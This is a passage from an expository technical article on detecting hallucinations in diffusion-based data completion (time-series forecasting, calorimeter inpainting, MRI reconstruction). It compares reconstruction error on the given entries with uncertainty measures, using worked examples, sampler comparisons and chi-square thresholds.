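# Reconstruction error on the given data as a measure of hallucination in generative models, compared with measures of uncertainty

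## Filling in missing data, and what counts as a hallucination

A generative model is a program that learns from examples to produce new data resembling them. Many such models can also fill in missing data, such as the rest of a photograph from its edges, a full medical scan from a shortened one, or next week's temperatures from this week's. Researchers call the filled-in part a hallucination when it looks right but is wrong. Users usually lack the true data to compare it with, so they need another check. One is reconstruction error on the given data, which measures how closely the output reproduces the values the model received. The main alternative is to measure uncertainty, meaning how much the model's outputs vary.

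*Hallucination Detection and Mitigation with Diffusion in Multi-Variate Time-Series Foundation Models* (Wichitwechkarn, Fox and Choudhary, 2025) describes a farm operator who wants plants to grow faster. The operator has a model of three quantities over time: temperature, plant biomass, and vapour pressure deficit, which measures how dry the air is and depends on temperature and humidity. The operator draws a better-than-average growth curve and has the model fill in the temperature and vapour pressure deficit curves that would produce it. Running a greenhouse by these curves costs money and may ruin the crop, and the operator has no way to tell whether they would work. The problem is worse because the operator asked for unusual growth, which is by definition rare in the records the model learned from. The answer could still be correct, as Wichitwechkarn and colleagues point out.

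### Given and generated entries

We can write the whole object as one list of numbers, x. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues use three quantities at 24 time steps in their tests, so x has 72 entries. If one complete curve is given, its 24 values are the given entries, and the 48 that the model fills in are the generated entries. A mask is a list of the same length with a 1 at every given entry and a 0 at every generated one. The positions of the ones determine the model's task. If the early time steps are given, the model forecasts the late ones. If both ends are given, it interpolates. If one whole curve is given, it proposes conditions to go with that curve. Time-series researchers call the given entries a prompt and the generated entries a response, in a deliberate parallel with chatbots.

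Multiplying x by the mask, entry by entry, blanks out the missing entries. This is the simplest example of a forward operator, the function A that turns a complete object into the data that would be measured from it. With measurement noise n, the data are y = A(x) + n. Raj and Esha (2026) use a plain mask in *Statistical validation of calorimeter inpainting with generative diffusion priors*. Their object is the reading of a calorimeter, a particle detector that records deposited energy on a grid of cells, some of which go dead. The grid has 24 × 64 = 1,536 cells. In the main comparison, an 8 × 8 block is dead, so a model must fill in 64 entries from the other 1,472.

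In other problems the operator A is more complicated. A magnetic resonance scanner can save time by recording only some of an image's spatial frequencies, and A then maps the image to those frequencies. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) imitates cheap low-field brain scanners with an operator that alters the contrast, coarsens the image by a factor of four and blurs it.

All these operators discard information. If x = (3, 5, 8) and a mask keeps the first two entries, the data are 3 and 5, and every list that begins with 3 and 5 gives the same data. The changes to an object that leave its measured data unchanged make up the null space of A. Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, call objects in the null space "invisible" to the imaging system. For a mask, the null space is the missing entries. The model fills these in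 by applying its prior, the regularities it learned from its training examples, to the data at hand.

Raj and Esha therefore require a good completion to match the given entries exactly and to fill in the missing entries with a plausible draw from all the values that could go with the given ones. Comparing the completion with y tests only the first requirement.

### How a diffusion model fills the gap

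Much of the work on this question uses diffusion models. Training one starts with spoiling good data. Take a clean example x₀, pick a step t between 1 and some last step T, and mix in random noise:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here ε is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1, and ᾱₜ is a number that the designer fixes in advance for each step. It falls from almost 1 at the start to almost 0 at step T, where hardly anything of the example remains. (Wichitwechkarn and colleagues use 1,000 steps, Raj and Esha 8,000.) A neural network receives xₜ and t and returns an estimate of the noise, ε̂. Training adjusts the network until the squared difference between ε̂ and ε is small on average. Turning the formula round then gives the predicted clean value, the network's estimate of what lay under the noise:

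x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ

If the clean value is 2, ᾱₜ is 0.64 and the noise is 0.5, then xₜ = 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.9. A perfect noise estimate recovers 2, and an estimate of 0.6 gives 1.925, which is off by only 0.075. At a much noisier step, with ᾱₜ = 0.01, the same error of 0.1 in the noise estimate changes the predicted clean value by almost 1. Predictions made from heavy noise are therefore unreliable even in a good model, and they become more reliable as the noise decreases.

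Generation runs in the opposite direction. The sampler, the procedure that applies the trained network step by step, starts from pure noise at step T. At each step, the network estimates the noise, and the sampler removes a little of it, adds a smaller amount of fresh noise, and moves down to step t − 1. The object is finished at step 0. Because the starting point and the fresh noise are both random, two runs produce different objects.

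Nothing so far ties the output to the given entries. One could train a new network for each pattern of gaps, but *RePaint* (Lugmayr, Danelljan and colleagues, 2022) conditions a network that was trained without masks. At every step, RePaint overwrites the given entries with their true values, noised by the noising formula to the level the list has just reached. It leaves the generated entries unchanged after denoising. The network therefore always receives a list at a single noise level, with the given part correct, and it denoises the rest to fit.

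Overwriting alone was not enough. In one example from Lugmayr and colleagues, a model filled a hole in a picture of a dog with fur that matched the coat but made no sense in that place. They attribute this to the noised copy, which RePaint draws without regard to the generated part. Each step introduces a new mismatch, and the late steps change the picture too little to fix it. Their remedy is to add noise to go back a step, denoise again, and repeat this several times so that the two parts can become consistent. The benefit levels off at about ten repeats. The repeats make the method slow. On the calorimeter data, 50 completions of an event took Raj and Esha about 663 seconds using RePaint with ten repeats and about 66 seconds using a method without repeats.

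Scores on the given entries depend on the last step. At step 0 the noise level is zero, so the "noised copy" is the given values themselves. Raj and Esha's version therefore returns the given entries exactly, whatever the model generated for the missing ones. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues instead take the network's final denoised values for the whole list, so their version returns the given entries only approximately.

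RePaint's conditioning is an approximation. Rout, Parulekar and colleagues (2023), in *A Theoretical Justification for Image Inpainting using Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, analysed a simplified linear setting and showed that a misalignment in the procedure biases the result, even in a two-state diffusion process. Raj and Esha's design isolates how much the sampler's error matters in practice. They drew their test events from the diffusion model itself, so the prior was right by construction and any systematic error had to come from the sampler. For each event they compared the true average energy in the dead block with 50 completions and expressed the miss in standard deviations of those completions. With a perfect sampler, the misses would average 0 with a spread of 1. RePaint gave 0.01 and 1.09. A different sampler on the same network, DDRM, gave −0.36 and 1.24, so it overestimated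 the energy and its completions varied too little. RePaint's bias looks mild on this evidence, but the DDRM figures show that a wrong completion can come from the sampler even when the network has learned its data well.

### Unlikely outputs and broken rules

Computer vision researchers once used "hallucination" as a positive term for the tasks of sharpening a coarse image or filling in a missing region, according to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022). Language researchers then applied it to text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. Other fields have since adapted the word to their own problems, so the same output can count as a hallucination under one definition but not another.

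One definition of hallucination depends only on how probable an output is under the distribution of the real data. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) count an output x as hallucinated if q(x) < ε, where q is the density of the real data and ε (a threshold here, unrelated to the noise above) is zero or vanishingly small. Such an output lies outside the support of the data, the region where real examples occur. They trained a diffusion model on small pictures with three columns. Triangles could appear only in the left column, squares only in the middle and pentagons only in the right, each with probability one half. No training picture therefore had the same shape twice, but some of the model's pictures did. A model trained on photographs of hands likewise produced hands with extra fingers. In a simpler test,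 the real data were numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in each cluster. The model sometimes produced numbers in the gaps between clusters, where a value such as 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest cluster's centre.

Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, objects that scientists often want what the training data lack. A generated structure that falls between known clusters may be an error or a discovery, and filtering out low-probability outputs discards both. This objection is stronger against the practice of filtering than against the definition of hallucination. Aithal and colleagues define q as the real distribution, so a structure that occurs in nature but hasn't been recorded would not count as hallucinated. Outside toy problems, though, q is unknown and the training data have to stand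 in for it, so Rathkopf's objection holds.

Wichitwechkarn and colleagues adapt the idea to completion by defining a distributional hallucination as a case where the given and generated entries together lie outside the distribution of a reference dataset. This is a matter of degree, so someone must choose a threshold. They accept that if the given entries are already unlike anything in the reference data, every possible answer is a distributional hallucination, even the right one. The farm operator's improved growth curve may well be such a case.

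Wichitwechkarn and colleagues therefore put more weight on what they call relational hallucination. Real-world quantities often obey a rule that links them, which can be written as f(x) = 0. The relational error is the size of the violation, |f(x)|, and an output is a relational hallucination when this error exceeds some threshold. For example, temperature and humidity determine vapour pressure deficit. At 25 °C and 60% relative humidity, the formula they use gives about 1.27 kilopascals, so a model that returned that temperature and humidity with a deficit of 0.90 would have a relational error of 0.37. But for most real data, including the link between weather and growth, nobody can write f down.

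Their toy example shows how much the two ideas differ. The data are triples that obey a + b = c. In the training set, a and b lie between 0 and 10, so c lies between 0 and 20.

- Given a = 21 and b = 22, a model answers c = 43. The triple is far outside the training data, so it is a distributional hallucination. The rule holds, and the relational error is |21 + 22 − 43| = 0.
- Given a = 1 and b = 2, a model answers c = 7. Each number is within its usual range, so a check of the entries one by one would find nothing amiss. The relational error is |1 + 2 − 7| = 4.

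The answer 7 is also a distributional hallucination. Every training triple obeys the rule, so a triple that breaks it cannot belong to the training distribution, even if each of its parts is ordinary. In that sense, relational hallucinations are a subset of distributional ones.

A model given only the sum, c = 10, might fill in a = 4 and b = 6 when the original triple was 3, 7 and 10. The relational error is zero, the completed triple looks like the training data, and the given entry is unchanged. The answer is therefore sound by every definition so far, even though a and b differ from their original values.

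Whether that is a fault depends on what the answer is for. Rathkopf's example is a website of computer-generated cats, whose images accurately show what cats look like but are all false as pictures of particular animals. The farm operator wants a recipe, so 4 and 6 are a good answer if they produce the desired total as well as 3 and 7 do. Raj and Esha's physicists want to know how much energy landed in the dead cells during one particular collision, so for them 4 and 6 are wrong, as they would be for a doctor reading a scan.

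### Contradicting the data, or merely going beyond it

Researchers who study text have terms for the difference. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which misrepresent material in the source document, from extrinsic ones, which add material that is not there. Ji and colleagues extend these terms to other tasks. One of their examples uses a table of basketball results, which is close to a list of given entries. The table lists the Houston Rockets with 18 wins and 5 losses. A generated report that puts the Rockets at 18–4 is intrinsic because it contradicts the table. A report that Houston has won six of its last seven games is extrinsic because the table neither supports nor refutes it. Ji and colleagues stress that extrinsic content is not always wrong and can be useful background.

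In imaging, "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination have stricter meanings, and both require the reconstruction to be wrong. Kim and colleagues compare a reconstruction x̂ with the true object x through the forward operator A. A hallucination is intrinsic if A(x̂) differs from A(x). It is extrinsic if x̂ is wrong but A(x̂) equals A(x), so that the error lies in the null space of A. The true object is unknown in practice, so a check for intrinsic hallucination compares A(x̂) with the measured data y and has to allow for noise. Kim and colleagues write that detecting extrinsic hallucinations requires ground truth or domain knowledge.

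The imaging definitions apply to masks without change, but they classify outputs differently from the relational definition. The answer 1 + 2 = 7 is an extrinsic hallucination because it keeps the given 1 and 2 but breaks the rule. If a model had returned 1.5, 2 and 3.5 for the same given entries, the output would satisfy the rule but be an intrinsic hallucination, because the given 1 came back as 1.5. The pair 4 and 6, in place of 3 and 7, is an extrinsic hallucination that breaks no rule.

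(The words are unstable even within language research. *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark for language models, redefines extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the training data, which brings it nearer to the distributional sense.)

Imaging researchers also exclude many wrong outputs from what they call hallucinations. Bhadra and colleagues reserve the word for false structures that come from the prior, not artifacts from, for example, a faulty description of the scanner. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, exclude blur, missing texture and small deviations in single pixels, and require a hallucination to look like meaningful content. They divide hallucinations into visible artifacts, which a viewer can often spot in the output alone, and plausible details that the measurement does not justify,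 which they judge by comparison with the truth.

Such judgements are hard even for specialists. Kim and colleagues asked two domain experts to mark the hallucinated patches in 50 images, and their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was only 0.30, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This disagreement affects any experiment that scores a detector against human labels.

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, argue that the definitions share one structure and differ in what they take as the reference for truth. In their example, a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When a user asks where Holmes lives, the model answers that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call this a hallucination because the answer contradicts the passage, but someone who studies factual questions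 would not. Under their definition, an output contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false under the chosen reference, and a claim can also be "unknown". In the troublesome sum, a = 4 is therefore unknown if the reference is only c = 10 and the rule, but false if the reference is the actual event. The choice of reference also determines what a detector needs.

| Meaning of hallucination | An output that counts | What one must know to detect it |
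|---|---|---|
| Outside the support | A hand with six fingers | The distribution of the real data |
| Distributional | 21 + 22 = 43 | The distribution of the reference data |
| Relational | 1 + 2 = 7 | The rule |
| Intrinsic | A given 1 that comes back as 1.5 | The given entries and the forward operator |
| Extrinsic | 4 + 6 = 10, when the truth was 3 + 7 | The full truth, or domain knowledge in its place |

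In ordinary use, a person has only the given entries, the model and perhaps some old data, and two families of scores can be computed from these. Reconstruction scores measure a distance. The error on the given entries compares the given values with the output's values for them; time-series researchers call it prompt error, and imaging researchers call it the measurement residual. The error on the whole output measures how far all the entries, given and generated, move when they pass once more through a trained denoiser. One can also hide some known values from the model and measure its error on those. Uncertainty scores measure spread across the denoising steps of a single generation, between several outputs for the same given entries, or between the outputs of separately trained models. Only the error on the given entries directly tests one of the definitions of hallucination, the intrinsic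 one. For the other definitions, each score is at best indirect evidence, and experiments have to show how well it works.

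## The error on the given entries: how it is computed and read

Once a model has filled in the missing entries, one can look at what has happened to the others. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues define prompt error as the root mean square difference between the output and the prompt:

prompt error = √[ (1/m) · Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)² ]

Here xᵢ is a given value, x̂ᵢ is the model's final value in the same position, and the sum covers only the m given entries. Suppose the given values are 20, 22 and 25, and the output has 20.1, 21.8 and 25.2 in their places. The squared differences are 0.01, 0.04 and 0.04. Their mean is 0.03, and the prompt error is the square root of that, about 0.17.

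Wichitwechkarn and colleagues leave the generated entries out of the formula because the true values are known only for the entries given in the prompt. For the farm operator, the score compares 24 growth values and omits the 48 values of temperature and vapour pressure deficit that the operator needs to check. The score can be a sign of hallucination only if a bad value among the 48 affects the reconstruction of the 24.

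### The version used in imaging

A scanner doesn't measure pixels directly, so there are no given pixels to compare. Imaging researchers instead compare the actual data y with A(x̂), the data that the reconstruction x̂ would have produced. The sum of the squared differences, ‖y − A(x̂)‖², is called the measurement residual. When A is a mask, it picks out the given entries, and the residual is m times the square of the prompt error, or 0.09 in the example above. Unlike the prompt error, which is an average, the residual grows with the number of measurements.

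Kim, Levy and Wetzstein (2025), in *Dual Ascent Diffusion for Inverse Problems*, relate the residual to probability. If the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in each measurement, the log-probability of the data given x̂ is −‖y − A(x̂)‖² / 2σ² plus a constant. A smaller residual means that x̂ makes the data more probable, and they treat this probability as an indicator of how much the prior has hallucinated. Jin and colleagues are more cautious, writing that residuals measure consistency with y but don't directly assess whether visible details agree with the true object. Their caution is justified, because an extrinsic hallucination by definition produces the same data as the true object.

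Real measurements contain noise, so even a perfect reconstruction does not reproduce them exactly. Kim, Levy and Wetzstein correct for this by subtracting the expected noise energy, which is the average of the squared noise summed over all measurements:

r(x̂) = ‖y − A(x̂)‖² − (expected noise energy)

If 100 measurements each have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the expected noise energy is 100 × 0.01 = 1. The true object would have a residual of about 1 before the correction and about 0 after it. An output with an uncorrected residual of 3 has a corrected residual of 2, so it differs from the data by more than noise would explain. Kim, Levy and Wetzstein interpret large positive values as hallucination or some other loss of fidelity. An output with an uncorrected residual of 0.1 has a corrected residual of −0.9, close to the minimum of −1. A value this far below zero is also a warning,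 because the output has reproduced nearly all of the noise, which is not part of the object.

The target is zero because an ideal sampler's corrected residual averages zero. Such a sampler produces posterior samples, which are random draws from all the objects that could have produced the data, weighted by their probability. Over many cases, these draws have the same statistical relation to the data as the true objects do, so their corrected residuals have the same average. This argument does not cover methods such as the solver in *Dual Ascent Diffusion*, which looks for the single most probable object, whose residual may not average zero.

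### Zero by construction

When a sampler's last step is to copy the given values into its output, as RePaint's is in the calorimeter study, the error on the given entries is zero no matter how well or badly the sampler fills the gaps.

The biased DDRM sampler had the same perfect score there. DDNM, another sampler that Raj and Esha tested, did too. It overwrites the given part of the predicted clean value before every step. Its misses in the dead block averaged 0.01 with a standard deviation of 1.03, which is close to ideal. Even their crudest baseline, which fills every dead cell with the average of the working ones, leaves the given values untouched. Its mean energy in the dead block was 0.648, against a true mean of 0.712.

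Pasting is also common outside physics. *Score-based diffusion models for accurate crystal-structure inpainting and reconstruction of hydrogen positions* (2026) uses RePaint-style sampling to complete crystal structures, and the final structure contains the known part unchanged.

Some samplers paste only partially. The last step of DDRM returns η times the given value plus (1 − η) times the network's estimate. The default, η = 1, is pure pasting. Raj and Esha note that any lower weight leaves the output inconsistent with the data. At η = 0.9, the error on the given entries would be a tenth of the network's error. The score thus depends on η as well as on the quality of the output, and two methods are comparable only if they treat the given entries the same way in their last step. For a method that pastes, one can still compute a meaningful score from the network's last predicted clean value,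 before the given values replace part of it.

### How a wrong answer disturbs the given values

Wichitwechkarn and colleagues keep the network's final values for the whole list instead of pasting the given entries back in at the end. The network receives no mask, so it cannot treat the given entries as more reliable than the others. If a generated value does not fit, the network can reduce the conflict by changing any entry, including the given ones.

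The addition rule a + b = c makes this concrete. The following calculation is an illustration and not an experimental result. Suppose that the given values are 1 and 2, that the model has generated 7, and that an ideal denoiser moves any triple to the nearest one that obeys the rule. The triples that obey it form a plane, and the shortest way to the plane changes all three numbers by the same amount. The sum 1 + 2 falls short of 7 by 4, so each number has to absorb a third of the gap:

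- a rises from 1 to 2.33.
- b rises from 2 to 3.33.
- c falls from 7 to 5.67.

The new triple obeys the rule, since 2.33 + 3.33 = 5.67 up to rounding. Both given entries have moved by 1.33, so the prompt error is 1.33. If the model had generated the correct 3, no entry would have moved and the prompt error would have been 0. For this rule and this denoiser, the prompt error is always one third of the relational error.

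Theory partly supports treating a denoiser this way. *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023) assumes that real data lie on a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Small random noise then points mostly away from the surface, so removing it is approximately the same as moving to the nearest point on the surface. The approximation requires the noise to be small compared with the distance from the surface within which that nearest point is unique. *Denoising as Projection* (2026) also describes a denoiser as a learned approximate projection, and its convergence proofs assume that the approximation is accurate.

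A wrong answer may lie too far from the surface for this to hold. A diffusion network receives a noise level along with its input, and *Enhancing Sample Generation of Diffusion Models using Noise Level Correction* (2024) points out that this level may not match the input's actual distance from the surface. Forcing the sample to satisfy a constraint can widen the mismatch. The triple (1, 2, 7) lies 2.31 from the plane, while the noise at the last step in Wichitwechkarn and colleagues' settings has a standard deviation of only 0.01.

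In their formulas, the last step changes a given value x to very nearly x + 0.01 · (ε − ε̂), where ε is the noise the sampler has just added and ε̂ is the network's estimate of it. The prompt error is therefore about a hundredth of the network's error in estimating the noise on the given entries. To move a given value by 1.33, the network would have to return a noise estimate of about −133, although the noise in its training rarely went beyond 3 in either direction. Prompt errors from a real network are likely to be far smaller than the one in the illustration.

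Even a correct answer would not score exactly zero. Noise that moves a triple along the plane produces another valid triple, so even an ideal denoiser cannot detect it. When the training data cover the plane widely, this leftover noise gives the correct triple (1, 2, 3) a typical prompt error of about 0.008. An output's score therefore has to be compared with the scores of sound outputs from the same model.

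The score also depends on the rule, because a given entry that has little weight in the rule hardly moves even when the answer is badly wrong. If the rule is changed to 0.1a + 0.1b = c, the correct answer for 1 and 2 is 0.3. If the model answers 4.3, the relational error is 4, as before. But the nearest valid triple now differs from the model's almost entirely in c, so the ideal denoiser moves the given entries by only 0.39 each.

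This may partly explain why Wichitwechkarn and colleagues found that prompt error followed the true relational error less consistently than a version of the score that covers all the entries. They used five datasets with known rules and three tasks, in which the model received two complete curves, one complete curve, or the first half of all three. They suggest that prompt error does worse because a relational hallucination is a mismatch between prompt and response, and prompt error covers only the prompt.

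### Setting an alarm level

In imaging, the noise level is often known and can be used to estimate how large a residual should count as a warning. The test uses the sum of the squared differences between y and A(x̂), with each difference first divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If x̂ is the true object, the differences contain only noise, and if that noise is independent and Gaussian, the sum follows a chi-square distribution with m degrees of freedom, which has mean m and standard deviation √(2m). For 100 given entries, the mean is 100 and the standard deviation is about 14. Palomar College's *Critical Values for Chi-Square* lists 124.3 as the 5% level, so a warning threshold of 124.3 would flag 5% of perfect outputs.

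If the output is wrong at one of the 100 entries by three times the standard deviation of the noise, the mean of the sum rises by only 3² = 9, to 109. The sum then passes 124.3 and sets off the alarm about 16% of the time. The error would have to be about five standard deviations to set off the alarm half the time.

The same error is easier to detect with fewer entries. The 5% levels in the table come from the Palomar table, except those for 250 entries, which come from Imperial College London's *Tables of the Chi-Squared distribution*.

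| Given entries | Alarm level (5% false alarms) | Chance of catching one entry that is wrong by three noise units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.84 | 85% |
| 10 | 18.31 | 49% |
| 100 | 124.34 | 16% |
| 250 | 287.88 | 11% |

Each correct entry adds its own random variation to the sum, and one wrong entry has to stand out against all of it.

These levels assume that x̂ was computed without the data used to test it, but a reconstruction is computed from those same data. *Everything you wanted to know about Data Analysis and Fitting* (2012) illustrates the effect with a straight line, which has two adjustable parameters, so a fit to N points leaves only N − 2 degrees of freedom. With two points, the line passes through both and the sum is exactly zero, even if the real relation is a curve. *Dos and don'ts of reduced chi-squared* (2010) warns that subtracting the number of parameters from N does not,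 in general, give the degrees of freedom once a model is nonlinear or includes a prior. *Fitting and Comparing Galactic Foreground Models for Unbiased 21-cm Cosmology* (2023) adds that the degrees of freedom of a nonlinear model can change during the fit, and calls it "grossly inadequate" to judge such a model by how close its chi-square per degree of freedom is to 1.

A diffusion model is nonlinear and has a strong prior, so both warnings apply. If the sampler has fitted some of the noise, sound outputs will have sums well below m, and an alarm at the textbook level will miss errors it should catch. An exact posterior sampler is an exception because its residuals follow the same distribution as the noise over many cases, so the textbook level gives the right rate of false alarms.

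The estimate of the noise level also has to be accurate. With 100 entries, underestimating the standard deviation by 10% raises the false alarm rate from 5% to about 46%. Overestimating it by 10% nearly eliminates false alarms, but the chance of catching the three-unit error drops below 1%. Estimating the noise from the residuals themselves doesn't help, because the sum is then close to m for both good and bad outputs.

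*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) assumes a fixed bound on the length of the noise vector rather than a noise distribution. A reconstruction counts as consistent if it reproduces the data to within that bound. Because the bound has to allow for unusually large noise, it is lenient when the noise is typical. With 100 Gaussian measurements, a bound that covers 99.9% of cases would let a single error of seven standard deviations of the noise pass about half the time.

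For the farm operator, neither kind of threshold is available. The growth curve is desired rather than measured, so it has no noise level. The operator can instead compute the score for many outputs on older data and see where the new score falls among those scores. Wichitwechkarn and colleagues calibrate their whole-list score this way, using quartiles from the training set, and the same procedure would work for prompt error. It is less reliable for an unusual prompt because the older scores come from ordinary prompts.

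### Totals and maps

A single total does not distinguish one large error from many small ones. An error of 0.3 noise units at each of 100 entries adds 100 × 0.09 = 9 to the sum of squares, the same as one error of three units. The small errors might be a slight shift in brightness, while the large one might be a spot that a doctor could mistake for disease.

A user can instead inspect the differences one by one or draw them as a map. With 100 entries, keeping the overall rate of false alarms at 5% requires an alarm level of about 3.5 noise units for each entry. The single three-unit error then triggers an alarm about one time in three, twice as often as with the total. The uniform shift triggers one about 8% of the time, half as often as with the total. The map is therefore better for finding small false details, and the total is better for detecting an overall drift.

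A map of residuals is easiest to read when the data are part of the object, as in the calorimeter or a photograph with a hole. In magnetic resonance imaging, the whole image contributes to every measured frequency, so a large residual at one frequency shows that something is wrong but not where in the image.

Average error can hide hallucinations even when the complete truth is known. Iagaru and colleagues note that hallucinations are often small details that root mean square error and other popular image metrics miss. They cite a study of accelerated brain scans in which 94.5% of cases had good or fair image quality, but 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artifacts, often in the brainstem and the deep grey matter. These were ratings of image quality, not residuals, but they show that an image can look good overall and still have local faults.

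### Samplers that minimise the same error

Many samplers use the error on the given entries to steer generation. Diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), the method that Jin and colleagues build on, takes an ordinary denoising step and then shifts the result in the direction that most reduces ‖y − A(x̂₀)‖², where x̂₀ is the current predicted clean value. Raj and Esha's gradient-guided sampler does the same with the working cells of the calorimeter, and also copies those cells' values into the sample. With such samplers, a low final error may show only that the optimisation succeeded.

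How much this matters depends on the denoiser. In the addition example, the ideal denoiser's prompt error is a third of the relational error, so reducing one also reduces the other, and repeated guidance steps with 1 and 2 held fixed would correct the 7 to 3. A trained network is only an approximate projection, so guidance may produce values that break the rule but still lead the network to estimate the given entries correctly. The score would then fall without the answer improving.

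The calorimeter results give some reason for concern. The misses of the gradient-guided sampler had a mean of 0.11 and a standard deviation of 1.21, both worse than those of DDNM, which uses no gradients. Its completions also exaggerated the differences between events. When the average completion of the dead block rose by one unit from event to event, the true energy rose by only 0.76, compared with 1.02 for DDNM. The guidance may not be the whole cause, because the two samplers differ in other ways, and Raj and Esha had to clip the network's estimates to keep the gradients from overflowing.

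Kim, Levy and Wetzstein's solver, DDiff, alternates between denoising and a gradient step on the residual. On 100 blurred ImageNet photographs, its average residual was 0.0046, compared with 0.0084 for another solver, DAPS. But the DAPS images were closer to the originals. Their peak signal-to-noise ratio, a logarithmic measure of closeness, was 25.90 decibels, compared with 22.29 for DDiff, which corresponds to about 2.3 times as much squared error for DDiff. The two measures agree on other tasks. When the solvers restored faces with 70% of the pixels missing, DDiff had both the lowest residual and the highest signal-to-noise ratio.

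Jin and colleagues changed only the denoising step in DPS, not the measurement correction, to make it less sensitive to small disturbances. On 1,000 faces with a large square missing, readers who could see the original preferred the new version in 102 cases and the old one in 10, and had no clear preference in the other 888. The effect is modest, but it suggests that some hallucinated content comes from the denoising step and remains after the correction towards the data. To test a guided sampler fairly, one can hide some of the known values from it and measure the error on those.

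## What the given entries cannot show when they are few

Chance heavily affects a score based on a handful of given entries, and the score misses errors that leave those entries unchanged. Averaging over more cases reduces the effect of chance, but the score still misses those errors.

### The effect of chance

If a model's errors on the given entries are independent and Gaussian, with mean 0 and variance s², then the sum of the squared errors on m entries, divided by s², follows a chi-square distribution with mean m and standard deviation √(2m). The standard deviation of the mean squared error, as a fraction of its expected value, is therefore √(2/m), which is 71% for 4 entries, 29% for the farm operator's 24, and 14% for 100.

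When few entries are given, choosing between models by this score can favor the worse one. Suppose one model has twice the error variance of another. The worse model gets the better score in about 26% of comparisons with 4 given entries, but in less than one in a thousand with 100. Estimates from a single case are also imprecise when entries are few. If the mean squared error is 1, the 95% confidence interval for the error variance s² runs from 0.36 to 8.3 with 4 entries and from 0.77 to 1.35 with 100.

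(Spotting a single wrong value is a different task, and having few entries makes it easier if the user knows the noise level.)

The noise is usually greater in a time series, because neighbouring errors tend to be correlated. If each of the operator's 24 errors has a correlation of 0.8 with the next, and the correlation decays geometrically with distance, the 24 entries give only about as much information as 6 independent ones. The relative noise is then 59%, compared with 29% for independent errors.

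A developer can reduce this noise by pooling errors across prompts. Twenty-five prompts with 4 independent entries each give 100 squared errors, enough to compare two models fairly well. But the operator has only one growth curve and wants to know about one answer. An average over other prompts describes how the model usually performs, which may not apply to this prompt because it is unusual.

### Errors that the data cannot reveal

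Even with many given entries, the score can fail to reveal that a sampler is biased. With the calorimeter's 1,472 working cells, the relative noise would be under 4%, yet the score could not distinguish Raj and Esha's biased sampler from their nearly unbiased one.

For example, a scanner might record only the average of an object's two pixels. Its forward operator is then the matrix A = [½ ½]. The objects (3, 7), (4, 6), (5, 5) and (0, 10) all produce a reading of 5. They differ from one another by multiples of (1, −1), which make up the null space of A, the set of vectors that A maps to 0. A thousand repeated readings would determine the average very precisely but give no information about the difference between the two pixels.

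Every object is the sum of a part that the data determine and a part in the null space. Here, (3, 7) = (5, 5) + (−2, 2). Errors split the same way. If the reconstruction is (4, 7), its error is (1, 0) = (½, ½) + (½, −½). The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths, 0.5 and 0.5, add up to the squared length of the error, which is 1. The measurement residual depends only on the first part, (½, ½).

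Bhadra and colleagues turn this split into two images, which they call hallucination maps. For the measured part, they use a matrix called the pseudoinverse to compute the smallest object that fits the data, then subtract it from the measured part of the reconstruction. In the example, a reading of 5 gives (5, 5), and subtracting this from (5.5, 5.5) gives a map of (½, ½). They can compute this map without knowing the true object, though with noisy data some of the noise ends up in it. For the null-space map, they subtract the null-space part of the true object, (−2, 2), from that of the reconstruction, (−1.5, 1.5). This requires the true object, because the reading would be 5 whatever the object's null-space part was.

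They don't count omissions as hallucinations. The reconstruction (5, 5) is wrong by 2 in each pixel, but its null-space part is zero, so the method has invented nothing and the null-space map is blank.

Outside toy examples, whether a feature is measured is a matter of degree. If a scanner records a feature at a hundredth of its strength, recovering it means multiplying the reading by 100, which turns noise of 0.1 into an error of 10. Bhadra and colleagues let the user set a tolerance and assign features that the noise would obscure to a generalised null space.

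Forcing a reconstruction to fit the data corrects only its measured part. Shifting (4, 7) to (3.5, 6.5) restores the average to 5 and reduces the residual to zero, but the error of (½, −½) remains. For methods that force this fit, Bhadra and colleagues consider the null-space map critical to understanding the prior's effect.

Bhadra and colleagues computed these maps for a simulated magnetic resonance scanner that skipped two thirds of the frequencies. One of the three reconstruction methods was a U-Net, a neural network that corrects a flawed image in a single pass, trained on 2,500 images of adult brains. The other two use no training images. Total variation favours images with few abrupt changes, and deep image prior fits an untrained network to the data. The test images were 69 further adult images and 69 from a study of children who had had epilepsy surgery, recorded on different scanners.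 In each reconstruction, they picked out the regions with the largest structured errors in the null space and measured the structural similarity to the truth there, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Method | Median similarity, adults | Median similarity, children |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Total variation | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Deep image prior | 0.73 | 0.76 |

The U-Net was clearly the best on patients like those it was trained on, but it lost that advantage on the children. In one child's scan, it also produced distinct false structures that the other two methods did not. The null-space part of such an error, however large, adds nothing to the residual.

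### All the realistic objects that fit

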